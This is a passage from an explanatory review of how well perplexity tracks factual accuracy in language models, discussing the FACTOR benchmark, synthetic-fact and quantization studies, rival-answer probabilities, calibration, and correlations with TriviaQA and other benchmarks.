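Size may also explain the result for OPT-66B, which has eleven times as many parameters as GPT-J-6B. The results in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* fit the hypothesis that scale especially helps a model memorize specific facts. But size can't explain why OPT-2.7B matched GPT-Neo-2.7B on FACTOR despite its worse perplexity. Something shared by the whole OPT family, such as training data, could explain both pairs. The published scores can't separate the effect of the choice of texts from that of their preparation, however. Zhang and colleagues also removed near-duplicate documents, of which they found the Pile "particularly full", and any such difference could have contributed.

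### Which measure matched what the models wrote?

To test whether FACTOR or perplexity is the better guide to factual accuracy when they disagree, Muhlgay and colleagues had GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B write text and checked the facts by hand. They chose these models because the two had similar perplexity but very different FACTOR accuracy.

The researchers took a true completion and one of its false versions, and identified the smallest claim that the edit had changed. Then they gave the model the prefix and the start of the sentence, up to where the two versions diverge, and let it continue. In the item about Donne, one false version says that he "declined the position of" Chief Justice, so the model would receive the article up to "After completing his term, he". The claim is that Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu. The researchers labeled the continuation true if it agreed with the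 claim, false if it contradicted it, and neutral otherwise.

They also labeled each pair of completions "right" if the model had given the true completion a higher mean log-probability than the false one, and "wrong" otherwise. For each model they took 100 pairs from each group and generated three continuations per pair, 1,200 in all. They discarded 14.5% of the samples because the output was badly formed or the supposedly false completion didn't contradict the true one. They calculated each model's overall accuracy by weighting the two groups by how common right and wrong pairs are in Wiki-FACTOR. Accuracy is the share of true continuations among those that were either true or false, so neutral text doesn't count.

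| Model | Group | Neutral | True | False | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Right | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | Wrong | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | All, weighted | 59.5% | 10.0% | 30.5% | 24.8% |
| OPT-66B | Right | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Wrong | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
| OPT-66B | All, weighted | 54.3% | 17.7% | 28.4% | 38.8% |

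The last row adds up to 100.4%. Its false share of 28.4% is probably an error, since 28.0% would bring the total to 100% and fit the stated accuracy.

OPT-66B was more accurate than the other model (38.8% vs. 24.8%), although their perplexities were nearly equal. Muhlgay and colleagues conclude that FACTOR is a better proxy than perplexity for factuality in a given domain.

Within each model, the result on a FACTOR pair predicts how accurately the model will write about that fact. When OPT-66B had preferred the true completion, 46.6% of its relevant statements were true, compared with 4.6% when it had preferred the false one. For GPT-J-6B, the figures were 30.0% and 10.5%.

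### Where the 14-point gap comes from

If FACTOR accuracy explained why OPT-66B wrote more accurately, OPT-66B should have had many more right pairs than GPT-J-6B. The paper doesn't state how many each model had, but the published table contains enough information to calculate it. For GPT-J-6B, true statements make up 11.3% of the right group, 5.4% of the wrong group and 10.0% overall. If *w* is the share of right pairs, then

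$$11.3\,w+5.4\,(1-w)=10.0$$

which gives a *w* of about 78%. The neutral and false columns give about 79%. For OPT-66B, the neutral and true columns give 80 to 81%. These shares are higher than the models' FACTOR accuracies because a pair has only one false completion, while an item has three.

The two models therefore differ by only about two points in their share of right pairs. If OPT-66B had the same share as GPT-J-6B but kept its own accuracy within each group, its overall accuracy would still be about 38%, so having more right pairs accounts for only about one point of the 14-point gap. The rest comes from differences within the groups. OPT-66B was 16.6 points more accurate than GPT-J-6B in the right group but 5.9 points less accurate in the wrong group.

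This is possible because getting a pair right shows only that a model gave the true statement a higher probability than one particular false one. Suppose two models are predicting the year Donne became Chief Justice, which was 1985. One gives 1985 a probability of 12% and 1987 a probability of 8%, while the other gives them 60% and 5%. Both get the pair right, but when they write freely, the first will usually produce a wrong year and the second the correct one. FACTOR accuracy correctly ranked OPT-66B above the model it was compared with, but it did not capture most of what made OPT-66B's writing more accurate.

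The many neutral outputs also affect the comparison. Counting them, 17.7% of OPT-66B's outputs made a true statement about the tested fact, compared with 10.0% of GPT-J-6B's. The shares that made a false statement were similar, at about 28% for OPT-66B and 30.5% for GPT-J-6B.

How often a model writes something neutral depends partly on where the researchers cut the sentence. If the false version changes only the year, the model receives everything up to "Nauru and Tuvalu in" and will very probably supply a date. If the change is in the first word, the model receives none of the sentence and can easily change the subject. The researchers sampled each model's right and wrong pairs separately, so the two models may have received different mixtures of early and late cuts, and of well-known and obscure facts.

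The sample is also small. If the discarded outputs were spread evenly, only about 460 true or false statements remain for the two models together, and OPT-66B's 4.6% in the wrong group represents about five true statements. Treating every statement as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24 points for the 14-point gap. But three continuations of the same prompt probably tend to be true or false together. If they always were, the interval would be about −3 to 31 points. The real uncertainty lies between these two cases, so OPT-66B was probably more accurate, but by an uncertain margin. The difference between the right and wrong groups stays significant for both models even if continuations of the same prompt were always true or false together.

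The experiment gives good evidence that a model's preferences on FACTOR pairs carry over to its writing. The evidence that FACTOR ranks models better than perplexity does is much weaker, because it comes from a single pair of models. Choosing the larger model would also have picked OPT-66B, and the researchers had no text from the two 2.7-billion-parameter models, which can't be ranked by size.

### What a replication would need

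The models and benchmarks are public, and AI21 Labs has released a script for scoring a model. The release notes don't mention the human labels or the list of 300 articles. A new study could do without the list by measuring perplexity on the prefixes of all 2,994 Wikipedia items, so that perplexity and FACTOR accuracy cover the same articles.

The most informative pairs would have the same number of parameters but come from different families. Pairs in which the smaller model has the higher FACTOR accuracy would also be useful, because FACTOR and size would then predict different winners. To test the training-data explanation, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their training text.

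*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) tested models whose further training included a privacy method that limits how much they can learn from any one record. The text these models wrote often had lower average perplexity than text from a model trained without the method, but it had lower FActScores. These perplexities are for the models' own output, so the result doesn't show that corpus perplexity would rank the models the same way.

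For the human check, both models should continue the same prompts, and the annotators shouldn't know which model wrote each continuation. Muhlgay and colleagues don't say whether their annotators knew, or how often two annotators agreed. Labeling one continuation per prompt, with more prompts, would also make better use of the annotators' time than labeling three. For example, if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller's formulas imply that labeling one answer to each of 300 questions gives an accuracy estimate with 40% less variance than labeling three answers to each of 100.

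A convincing study would still have to be much larger than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, such as 30% against 35%, it would need about 1,400 statements labeled true or false from each model. If 57% of outputs were neutral again, researchers would have to label about 3,200 outputs per model, though using the same prompts for both models should reduce that number somewhat. The statistical methods are decades old, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies them to paired questions and repeated answers.

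Researchers could also learn more from each FACTOR item by recording how strongly a model prefers the true completion. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that small models predicted the ranking of larger ones better on 90% of the benchmarks tested when the usual score, such as accuracy, was replaced with the bits per byte of the correct answer. Applied to FACTOR, that method would measure only how well a model predicts true sentences, which perplexity already measures. The difference in mean log-probability between the true completion and the highest-scoring false one would keep the comparison with falsehoods and also distinguish a model that barely prefers 1985 to 1987 from one that strongly prefers it.

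## Why can two models with the same perplexity differ in factual accuracy?

Perplexity reduces thousands of predictions to one number, which loses information about facts. It averages over every token, although few tokens carry a fact. At each position it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next, so it isn't affected by how the model divided the remaining probability among other tokens. It also combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. Any of these could have contributed to the difference in how accurately GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B wrote, even though they had nearly the same perplexity.

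### Few tokens carry facts

Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 tokens in a text carry facts, such as names and dates, and that two models have these average losses in nats:

| Model | 960 other tokens | 40 fact tokens | All 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.90 | 4.0 | 1.984 |
| Second | 1.95 | 2.8 | 1.984 |

Both models have a perplexity of 7.27, but the second typically gives the right fact token a probability of 6.1% (a loss of 2.8 nats), over three times the first model's 1.8% (4.0 nats). Their average losses are equal because the first model's loss is 0.05 nats lower on each of the other tokens, and there are 24 times as many of those. Familiarity with a website's style or formatting could easily produce that 0.05-nat advantage.

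*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes a method that compares a single model's perplexity on two nearly identical prompts and calculates how much of the difference comes from the "pivotal tokens", the few that ought to matter. A comparison of two models could similarly report the loss on fact tokens separately from the average over all tokens, though someone would first have to mark the fact tokens.

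### Can fluency and recall come apart?

The example assumes that a model can get better at ordinary tokens without getting better at facts. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested this in *Facts in Stats* with an artificial language. Each sequence had 50 tokens. Two of them formed a "fact", a pair of tokens that always go together, like a country and its capital. The other 48 were filler from a random process in which each token depends on the one before.

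The language had 100 facts and ten templates. Depending on the experiment, the templates differed in their filler probabilities, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both. The researchers gave a trained model the first half of a sequence, which contained the first token of a fact, and had it generate the second half. They then scored separately whether the model produced the fact's correct second token, whether it put a fact token in the right position, and whether its filler followed the template's probabilities.

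Every model eventually did perfectly on combinations of fact and template from its training data. Differences appeared when a fact turned up in a new template. If each fact had appeared in only one or two templates during training, the outcome depended on how the templates varied:

| What varied between templates | Recall of facts | Prediction of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | Failed | Unaffected |
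| Filler probabilities only | Slightly slower to develop | Got worse with long training |
| Both | Failed | Got worse with long training |

Recall can therefore fail while general prediction stays good, and the reverse can happen too. A perplexity test on familiar combinations would have missed both failures, because the models handled those combinations perfectly.

These models had only four layers, and the filler had a vocabulary of three tokens, so the results show what is possible but not how common it is. They also include some evidence for perplexity as a proxy for factual accuracy. When Behnia and colleagues made the filler harder to predict, the models learned the facts more slowly too. Predicting the filler and recalling the facts therefore develop together to some extent, which is one reason to expect perplexity and factual accuracy to correlate across models of very different quality.

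### Common facts outweigh rare ones

Even a loss calculated only on fact tokens would be an average dominated by common facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured this effect while studying a way to make training cheaper. They trained small transformers, with fewer than 50 million parameters in the main comparisons, using either 16-bit numbers or simulated NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format.

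The training data included biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. The researchers divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Afterwards they prompted each model for the facts and calculated how many more exposures the 4-bit model needed to reach the same recall:

| | Biographies only | Biographies mixed into web text |
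|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposures needed, after equal training | 1.32 times (95% interval 1.16 to 1.50) | 1.52 times (1.35 to 1.71) |
| Exposures needed, at equal validation loss | 1.25 times (1.13 to 1.38) | 1.22 times (1.10 to 1.36) |

The last row comes closest to comparing two models with the same perplexity. For it, Lu and Zhang compared the finished 4-bit model with an earlier checkpoint of the 16-bit model that had the same loss.

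In the runs with only biographies, the 4-bit model's loss on facts seen one to four times was 0.67 to 0.85 nats higher than the 16-bit model's. For facts seen 32 times or more, the difference was at most 0.07 nats. Averaged equally over all facts, the gap was 0.32 nats. But the validation text repeated each fact in proportion to its frequency in training. With that weighting, the gap was only 0.04 nats, because half of the fact tokens came from facts seen 256 times, which both models had learned. The three rarest groups held a third of the facts but supplied only 1.4% of the fact tokens. The template words repeated in every biography reduced the average gap further.

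In the runs with web text, the validation set contained none of the invented people. This is closer to ordinary practice, where a held-out sample lacks most of the rare facts a model should have learned.

Part of the recall gap arises because the 4-bit model's calculations are less precise when it answers. When both models answered using 16-bit calculations, the ratio at equal loss was 1.21 for the biographies alone. For the web-text runs it was 1.11, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.26, so a real difference there is less certain. Another experiment avoided the problem by using 4-bit numbers only to calculate how to adjust the model after each prediction. Loss rose by 0.1%, but the model needed 13% more exposures per fact.

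Engineers who judge a fix by its effect on loss can therefore overestimate how much knowledge it restores. In the biography runs, an adapted version of Nvidia's published training recipe removed 60% of the 4-bit model's excess loss but only 42%, on a logarithmic scale, of the extra exposures it needed.

### How models divide their capacity

Training minimizes the same kind of average that perplexity measures, and this can also affect which facts a model learns at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text in different proportions. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on a larger set of biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies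 made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model as having limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the average loss most. In an invented example, biographies are 10% of the training text and web text is the other 90%. One more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 0.05 or the loss on web text by 0.01. Weighted by their shares of the text, those gains are 0.005 and 0.009, so the capacity goes to web text. A larger model has already learned the easier patterns of web text, so another unit might lower the loss there by only 0.004, a weighted gain of 0.0036. The capacity then goes to biographies. Recall of biographical facts can therefore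 jump after a small change in model size or the data mixture.

One remedy was to discard some of the biographies at random. The remaining ones then appeared more often, and the models memorized more biographies in total. Real facts may be less vulnerable than the ones in these biographies, since a fact from Wikipedia often appears on many other pages too.

Models of different designs can also divide their capacity differently. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared standard "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, with mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks but sends each token through only two of them, so the model can store much more without a matching increase in computation.

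Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 65 billion tokens and measured their perplexity on 5,000 held-out sequences from the same data mixture. At the same perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models consistently scored higher on five sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but about the same on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. The researchers suggest that a model can reach a given perplexity either by memorizing more or by reasoning better, and that its architecture influences which it does.

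This is some of the most direct evidence that models with equal perplexity can differ in factual accuracy. However, the training data included training questions from the same benchmarks, so some of the advantage may come from memorizing those questions rather than from learning facts from ordinary text. Many large models are mixtures of experts, and using perplexity to compare one with a dense model could underestimate the mixture's factual accuracy.

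### The probability of rival answers

Two models can differ in accuracy even if they give the right answer exactly the same probability. Suppose they must complete the sentence about Donne, who became Chief Justice in 1985:

| Model | 1985 (true) | Strongest rivals | Other years | Log-loss | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 1984, 1986 and 1987 at 0.20 each | 0.10 in total | 1.20 | 1985 |
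| Second | 0.30 | 1987 at 0.40 | 0.30 in total | 1.20 | 1987 |

Suppose two models each assign a probability of 0.30 to the correct year in a sentence. The first gives every other token a lower probability, while the second gives the wrong year, 1987, a higher one. Their log-loss on this token is the same because it depends only on the probability of the correct year. But if each model always writes its most likely token, the first will be right and the second will be wrong. A FACTOR item with 1987 as the false completion would also distinguish them.

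How much this matters depends on how the model selects each token. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, both models write 1985 in 30% of attempts, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided. Many applications first lower a setting called temperature, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If every other year has a probability of 0.01, the first model then writes 1985 about 43% of the time and the second about 36%.

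*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Two models assign a probability of 0.4 to each of the seven tokens in "Where's my tiramisu?", so both score about 0.46 bits per byte. One model gives every alternative token a lower probability, but the other gives one alternative at each position a probability of 0.5, so its most likely tokens spell "There'd be calzone!"

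They use the example to explain a result from their own experiments. They trained models with about a billion parameters to read text as either tokens or single bytes. At one training budget, all four types of byte model had lower bits per byte than the ordinary token model but did worse on most benchmarks. The curves they fitted to their results imply that, at 1.0 bits per byte, an ordinary token model averages about 39% accuracy over six benchmarks and an ordinary byte model about 34%. One of the six is Natural Questions, which tests factual recall.

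Marathe and colleagues didn't report the rivals' probabilities in these experiments, so competition is only a possible cause of the gap. The byte models also use more computation for the same amount of text, which the researchers suggest may change the distributions these models learn.

The evidence on rival answers in multiple-choice tests is better. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score followed the computation used to train it. They did this for several scores, from the log-probability of the correct choice to whether the model got the question right.

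On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct choice followed computation closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the correct choice by the total for all the choices, which takes the wrong ones into account, reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

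The wrong choices make accuracy harder to predict because their probabilities often rose along with that of the correct choice as models improved, perhaps because better models assign higher probability to more of the plausible options. For a given probability of the correct choice, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, since a change affects accuracy only where a wrong choice is close enough in probability to overtake the right one.

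The study concerns training computation rather than perplexity, and single questions rather than whole benchmarks, whose average scores are steadier. It still helps explain why a smooth improvement in loss can come with uneven gains in accuracy. It also raises a problem for FACTOR, where the result depends on which false completions InstructGPT happened to write. If InstructGPT had written 1983 instead of 1987, the second model in the Donne example would have got the item right without having learned anything different.

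A model's perplexity can also get worse without changing which answer it ranks highest. If compressing a model halves the probability of every option, the right answer might fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and the closest wrong answer from 0.20 to 0.10, so the right answer still ranks first. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) gives this as one reason why the correlation between perplexity and accuracy in compressed models ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

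### Accuracy and confidence

A wrong answer adds more log-loss when the model is confident in it. A model that becomes more accurate can therefore get a worse perplexity if its confidence rises too quickly. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) calculate how much extra accuracy is needed to offset a rise in confidence.

They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability, *c*. If the model is right on a share *a* of the questions, the correct answer has probability *c* on those and 1 − *c* on the rest. The average log-loss is

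$$L=-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Now let the confidence change to *c′*. Setting the new loss equal to the old one and solving for the new accuracy gives

$$a'=\frac{-\ln(1-c')-L}{\ln c'-\ln(1-c')}$$

Plotting *a′* against *c′* produces an equal-perplexity curve. When *c′* is above one half, models above the curve have lower perplexity than the original, and models below it have higher perplexity.

Take a model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80. Its log-loss is 0.5004. If its confidence rises to 0.95, the accuracy it needs to keep the same loss is (2.9957 − 0.5004) / 2.9444, or about 84.7%. A model that improved to only 83% would look worse by perplexity. The reverse can happen to a hesitant model, as the last two rows show:

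| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| 83% | 0.95 | 0.552 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.570 | 1.77 |

Accuracy falls by five points from the third row to the fourth, but perplexity still improves because the model in the third row was much less confident than its accuracy justified.

For any given accuracy, log-loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, and a model that is 95% sure but right 83% of the time can mislead people. The ranking in the table may therefore suit someone who wants a single score for both accuracy and calibration, but it is unsuitable for judging which model gets more facts right.

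If each model is equally confident on every question, these reversals require at least one model to be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Between two well-calibrated models, the more accurate one would always have the lower loss. But real models are more confident in some answers than others, and then good calibration no longer guarantees this. Suppose one perfectly calibrated model is certain and correct on half of the questions and guesses on the rest at 50%, which gives it an accuracy of 75% and a log-loss of 0.347. Another perfectly calibrated model, with a confidence of 0.89 on every question, has the same log-loss but is right 89% of the time, 14 points more often.

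### A theorem about copying

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a confident model can make a mistake that hardly affects perplexity. Their theorem concerns a task in which a model receives a string of zeros and ones and must repeat it exactly. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, and its way of encoding positions meets a technical condition called compactness, as most common methods do.
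- It always outputs the more likely bit, and its log-probabilities can't fall below some fixed limit.
- There is an infinite string whose every beginning, of whatever length, the model copies correctly, giving each right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

Then for any small number ε, and for every length *N* above some threshold, there is a string of length *N* that the model copies incorrectly although its log-loss on that string is below

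$$-\ln(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon$$

If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, γ is zero, and the log-loss on the strings it copies incorrectly approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof changes one bit of the original string. In a long enough input, this change has almost no effect on this kind of transformer's predictions, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss on that bit is bounded, so its contribution to the average loss over *N* bits approaches zero as *N* grows. For example, suppose a model gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99 everywhere except at one error, where it gives it 0.01. Over 1,000 bits, its average log-loss is 0.0146 and its perplexity is 1.015. Without the error, they would be 0.0101 and 1.010.

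The researchers tested the prediction on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, using strings of only zeros and strings of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the log-losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its reply too early.

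By the same arithmetic, a long biography with one wrong date can have nearly the same perplexity as a correct one. But in the theorem, the model errs because it barely responds to the difference between two long, nearly identical inputs. Most wrong dates have other causes, such as the model seeing the fact too few times in training. The theorem also guarantees only one failure at each length and gives no estimate of how common failures are. It concerns single passages under one model, so it doesn't show that perplexity would rank two models wrongly.

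### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

To find out how often the model with lower perplexity is the less accurate one, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, then compared the saved versions' log-loss with a standard accuracy score.

The training strings had up to 16 bits. On new strings of those lengths, the correlation between log-loss and accuracy was −0.94, so the version with the lower loss was nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate version on these long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

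The experiment suggests that perplexity works best as a guide when the test resembles the training data, but parity differs from recalling facts. A simple rule gives the parity of a string of any length, so a model that has partly learned the rule can be confident and often right on unfamiliar inputs. No rule gives the year of someone's appointment, so a model that never trained on that fact can't reliably get it right, even if it is confident. All the versions also came from one training run, so the correlations may not hold for models from different developers.

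Comparing base models on Wikipedia is closer to the case of the short strings, because nearly all of them have trained on encyclopedic text. Recent news or specialist medical writing may be closer to the case of the long strings, where a model's confidence could affect its perplexity more than its knowledge does. Researchers could test this by comparing an open language model's log-loss and accuracy on the same facts at each saved stage of training, first for familiar subjects and then for unfamiliar ones.

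## How closely does perplexity track factual question answering across models?

Perplexity predicts scores on factual questions very well across base models that differ widely in quality. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence, from tests of 31 public models on 12 benchmarks. The title refers to compression because a token to which a model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a model that predicts a text better can also compress it into less space.

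Nineteen of the models were general-purpose ones from nine families, with 6 to 72 billion parameters. For these, Huang and colleagues measured bits per character on 131 million characters of web pages from September and October 2023. They chose the newest pages available to reduce the risk that the models had trained on them, and gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. They then compared the results with scores on five benchmarks:

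| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with bits per character | Typical error of a straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions from memory | −0.951 | 2.2 points |
| Natural Questions | Answer people's search queries from memory | −0.925 | 2.3 points |
| ARC Challenge | Choose answers to school science questions | −0.913 | 2.3 points |
| MMLU | Choose answers to exam questions in many subjects | −0.890 | 2.1 points |
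| HellaSwag | Choose plausible endings | −0.881 | 1.6 points |

Huang and colleagues point out that rewording a prompt can change a score by about two points, so the straight line fits about as well as anyone could expect. TriviaQA, which has the strongest correlation, is also one of the purest tests of recall. The model is given five example questions, writes an answer, and gets credit only for an exact match. With 19 models, however, the 95% interval for TriviaQA's correlation runs from about −0.87 to −0.98, so its lead over the other benchmarks could be due to chance.

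The strength of the correlation depends on the text used. When the researchers measured bits per character on code instead of web pages, the correlation with the knowledge benchmarks was much weaker. Using textbooks instead of web pages strengthened the correlation with MMLU from −0.890 to −0.930; textbooks are closer to exam material.

Perplexity reflects something about knowledge that the number of parameters misses, so it is more than an indirect measure of model size. In the published scores, 16 pairs of these models have the same nominal size, either 7 or 13 billion parameters, and in 15 of them the model with fewer bits per character had the higher TriviaQA score. Among pairs of different sizes, the larger model had the lower score in 20 of 154 cases, or 13%, if Mixtral-8x7B counts as 47 billion parameters. The model with fewer bits per character had the lower score in 7% of all pairs.

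### How often does perplexity pick the wrong model?

Someone choosing between two models needs to know how often the one with the lower perplexity will answer fewer questions correctly. If both measures are normally distributed across models and have correlation *r*, the chance for a random pair is

$$P(\text{misordered})=\frac{\arccos|r|}{\pi}$$

Even TriviaQA's correlation of −0.951 implies that perplexity puts 10% of model pairs in the wrong order, and MMLU's −0.890 implies 15%.

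Most of those mistakes involve models with similar perplexity. For two models whose bits per character differ by *d* standard deviations, the chance is

$$P(\text{misordered}\mid d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|r|\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 19 models have a standard deviation of 0.037 bits per character, which gives these figures for TriviaQA:

| Gap in bits per character | Predicted gap on TriviaQA | Chance that the order is wrong |
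|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 point | 38% |
| 0.01 | 2 points | 28% |
| 0.02 | 4 points | 12% |
| 0.04 | 8 points | 1% |

The actual scores fit this pattern fairly well. Two of the 171 possible pairs are tied on one of the measures, and bits per character misorders 12 of the other 169. It misorders 5 of the 19 pairs that are no more than 0.01 apart and 7 of the remaining 150. In one of the larger mistakes, Llama-2-13B has fewer bits per character than Falcon-40B (0.581 against 0.593) but a lower TriviaQA score (63.1% against 66.9%).

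Perplexity was least useful for choosing among the best models. Across the five models with more than 50 billion parameters and Mixtral, which has similar ability, its correlation with TriviaQA scores was only −0.35, and it misordered 6 of the 13 untied pairs. These six models all scored between 68% and 72%, though, and two of the misordered pairs differed by just 0.1 points. The seven smallest models covered a similar range of bits per character but a much wider range of scores, from 52% to 63%, and perplexity misordered only 2 of their 21 pairs.

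These figures suggest which FACTOR reversals could be ordinary scatter. If a token averages four characters, the perplexities of GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B differ by about 0.01 bits per character. With a gap that small, the model with the worse perplexity would score higher on TriviaQA about 28% of the time, so a reversal there would be unsurprising. For GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-2.7B, the gap is about 0.04, and the model with the better perplexity should almost always score higher. Their near-tie on FACTOR is therefore harder to explain by scatter, although FACTOR and TriviaQA are different tests.

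Some of the scatter is measurement noise. Huang and colleagues drew three separate samples of web pages and found that a model's result varied by about 0.002 bits per character, so a gap that small between two models means little. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single benchmark varies considerably between checkpoints of the same model, especially when the model is small. A noisy benchmark can make perplexity look like a worse guide to knowledge than it is.

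### Do models with the same loss know the same amount?

Comparing models with equal loss is a more direct test than computing a correlation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and nearly the same design. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks after every 43 billion tokens of training. At any given loss, models of different sizes had similar scores. A small model trained for longer and a large model trained for less time would therefore do about equally well on TriviaQA if they reached the same loss.

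The correlation between loss and TriviaQA accuracy was −0.994, but most of the points are successive checkpoints of three training runs, and any two measures that improve steadily during training will correlate strongly. The curves for different model sizes also coincide, which is better evidence. Du and colleagues confirmed this with 28 more models, each trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. However, they judged the agreement from graphs and did not estimate how much accuracy might still differ between models with equal loss.

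In their results, MMLU scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to rise. Two models with different losses above that point would therefore differ in accuracy on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only well-trained models, so their finding is limited to such models.

Du and colleagues state that the losses of models trained on different text are not directly comparable. They suggest measuring every model on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. They didn't test mixture-of-experts or non-transformer models.

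A common test text makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{answers}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{answers}}$$

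where each *E* is the lowest loss that models trained on a given dataset could reach, and *K* and κ set the curve's steepness and shape. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings left the curve almost unchanged. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, and so did switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very different design. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly.

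This supports the view that training data caused the five-point difference between the GPT-Neo and OPT families on FACTOR. The evidence is indirect because the nine benchmarks that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used included MMLU but no test of recall like TriviaQA, and because loss on the correct answer does not measure the probability of rival answers.

Huang and colleagues' scores show a similar difference between families. The three Llama-2 models scored 2.6 to 4.0 points lower on TriviaQA than the straight line through all 19 models predicts. No other family fell that far below the line at every size. One possible reason is familiarity with the style of the test pages, as with the GPT-Neo models on the Pile. Two models from different developers, Llama-1-65B and Qwen-72B, both scored 0.557 bits per character, and they answered 70.6% and 68.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, respectively.

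When the training data comes from one source, loss seems to be a safer guide. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited amount of training text. It plotted each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, including TriviaQA's, against its loss on ordinary text, and models of all sizes and methods fell on one curve. It used loss on the answers instead of accuracy because models this small get almost no TriviaQA questions right.

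*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) chose its training methods by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end, so the results could not influence that choice. The method with the lowest loss, which combined the predictions of several models, outperformed the best conventional model by more than 9% on average across three benchmarks. These covered practical physical reasoning and school science, so only part of the gain could reflect recall of facts.

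Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) argue against relying on such relationships in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, changed direction, jumped suddenly, got worse or showed no trend.

They also found that the choice of test text could reverse a comparison. When perplexity was measured on C4, a web dataset, models trained on another dataset called RedPajama did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, than C4-trained models with the same perplexity. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4-trained models did better. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that perplexity on code should be a poor predictor of answers about English passages, but the example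 shows that a claim that one model has lower perplexity than another needs to specify the test text.

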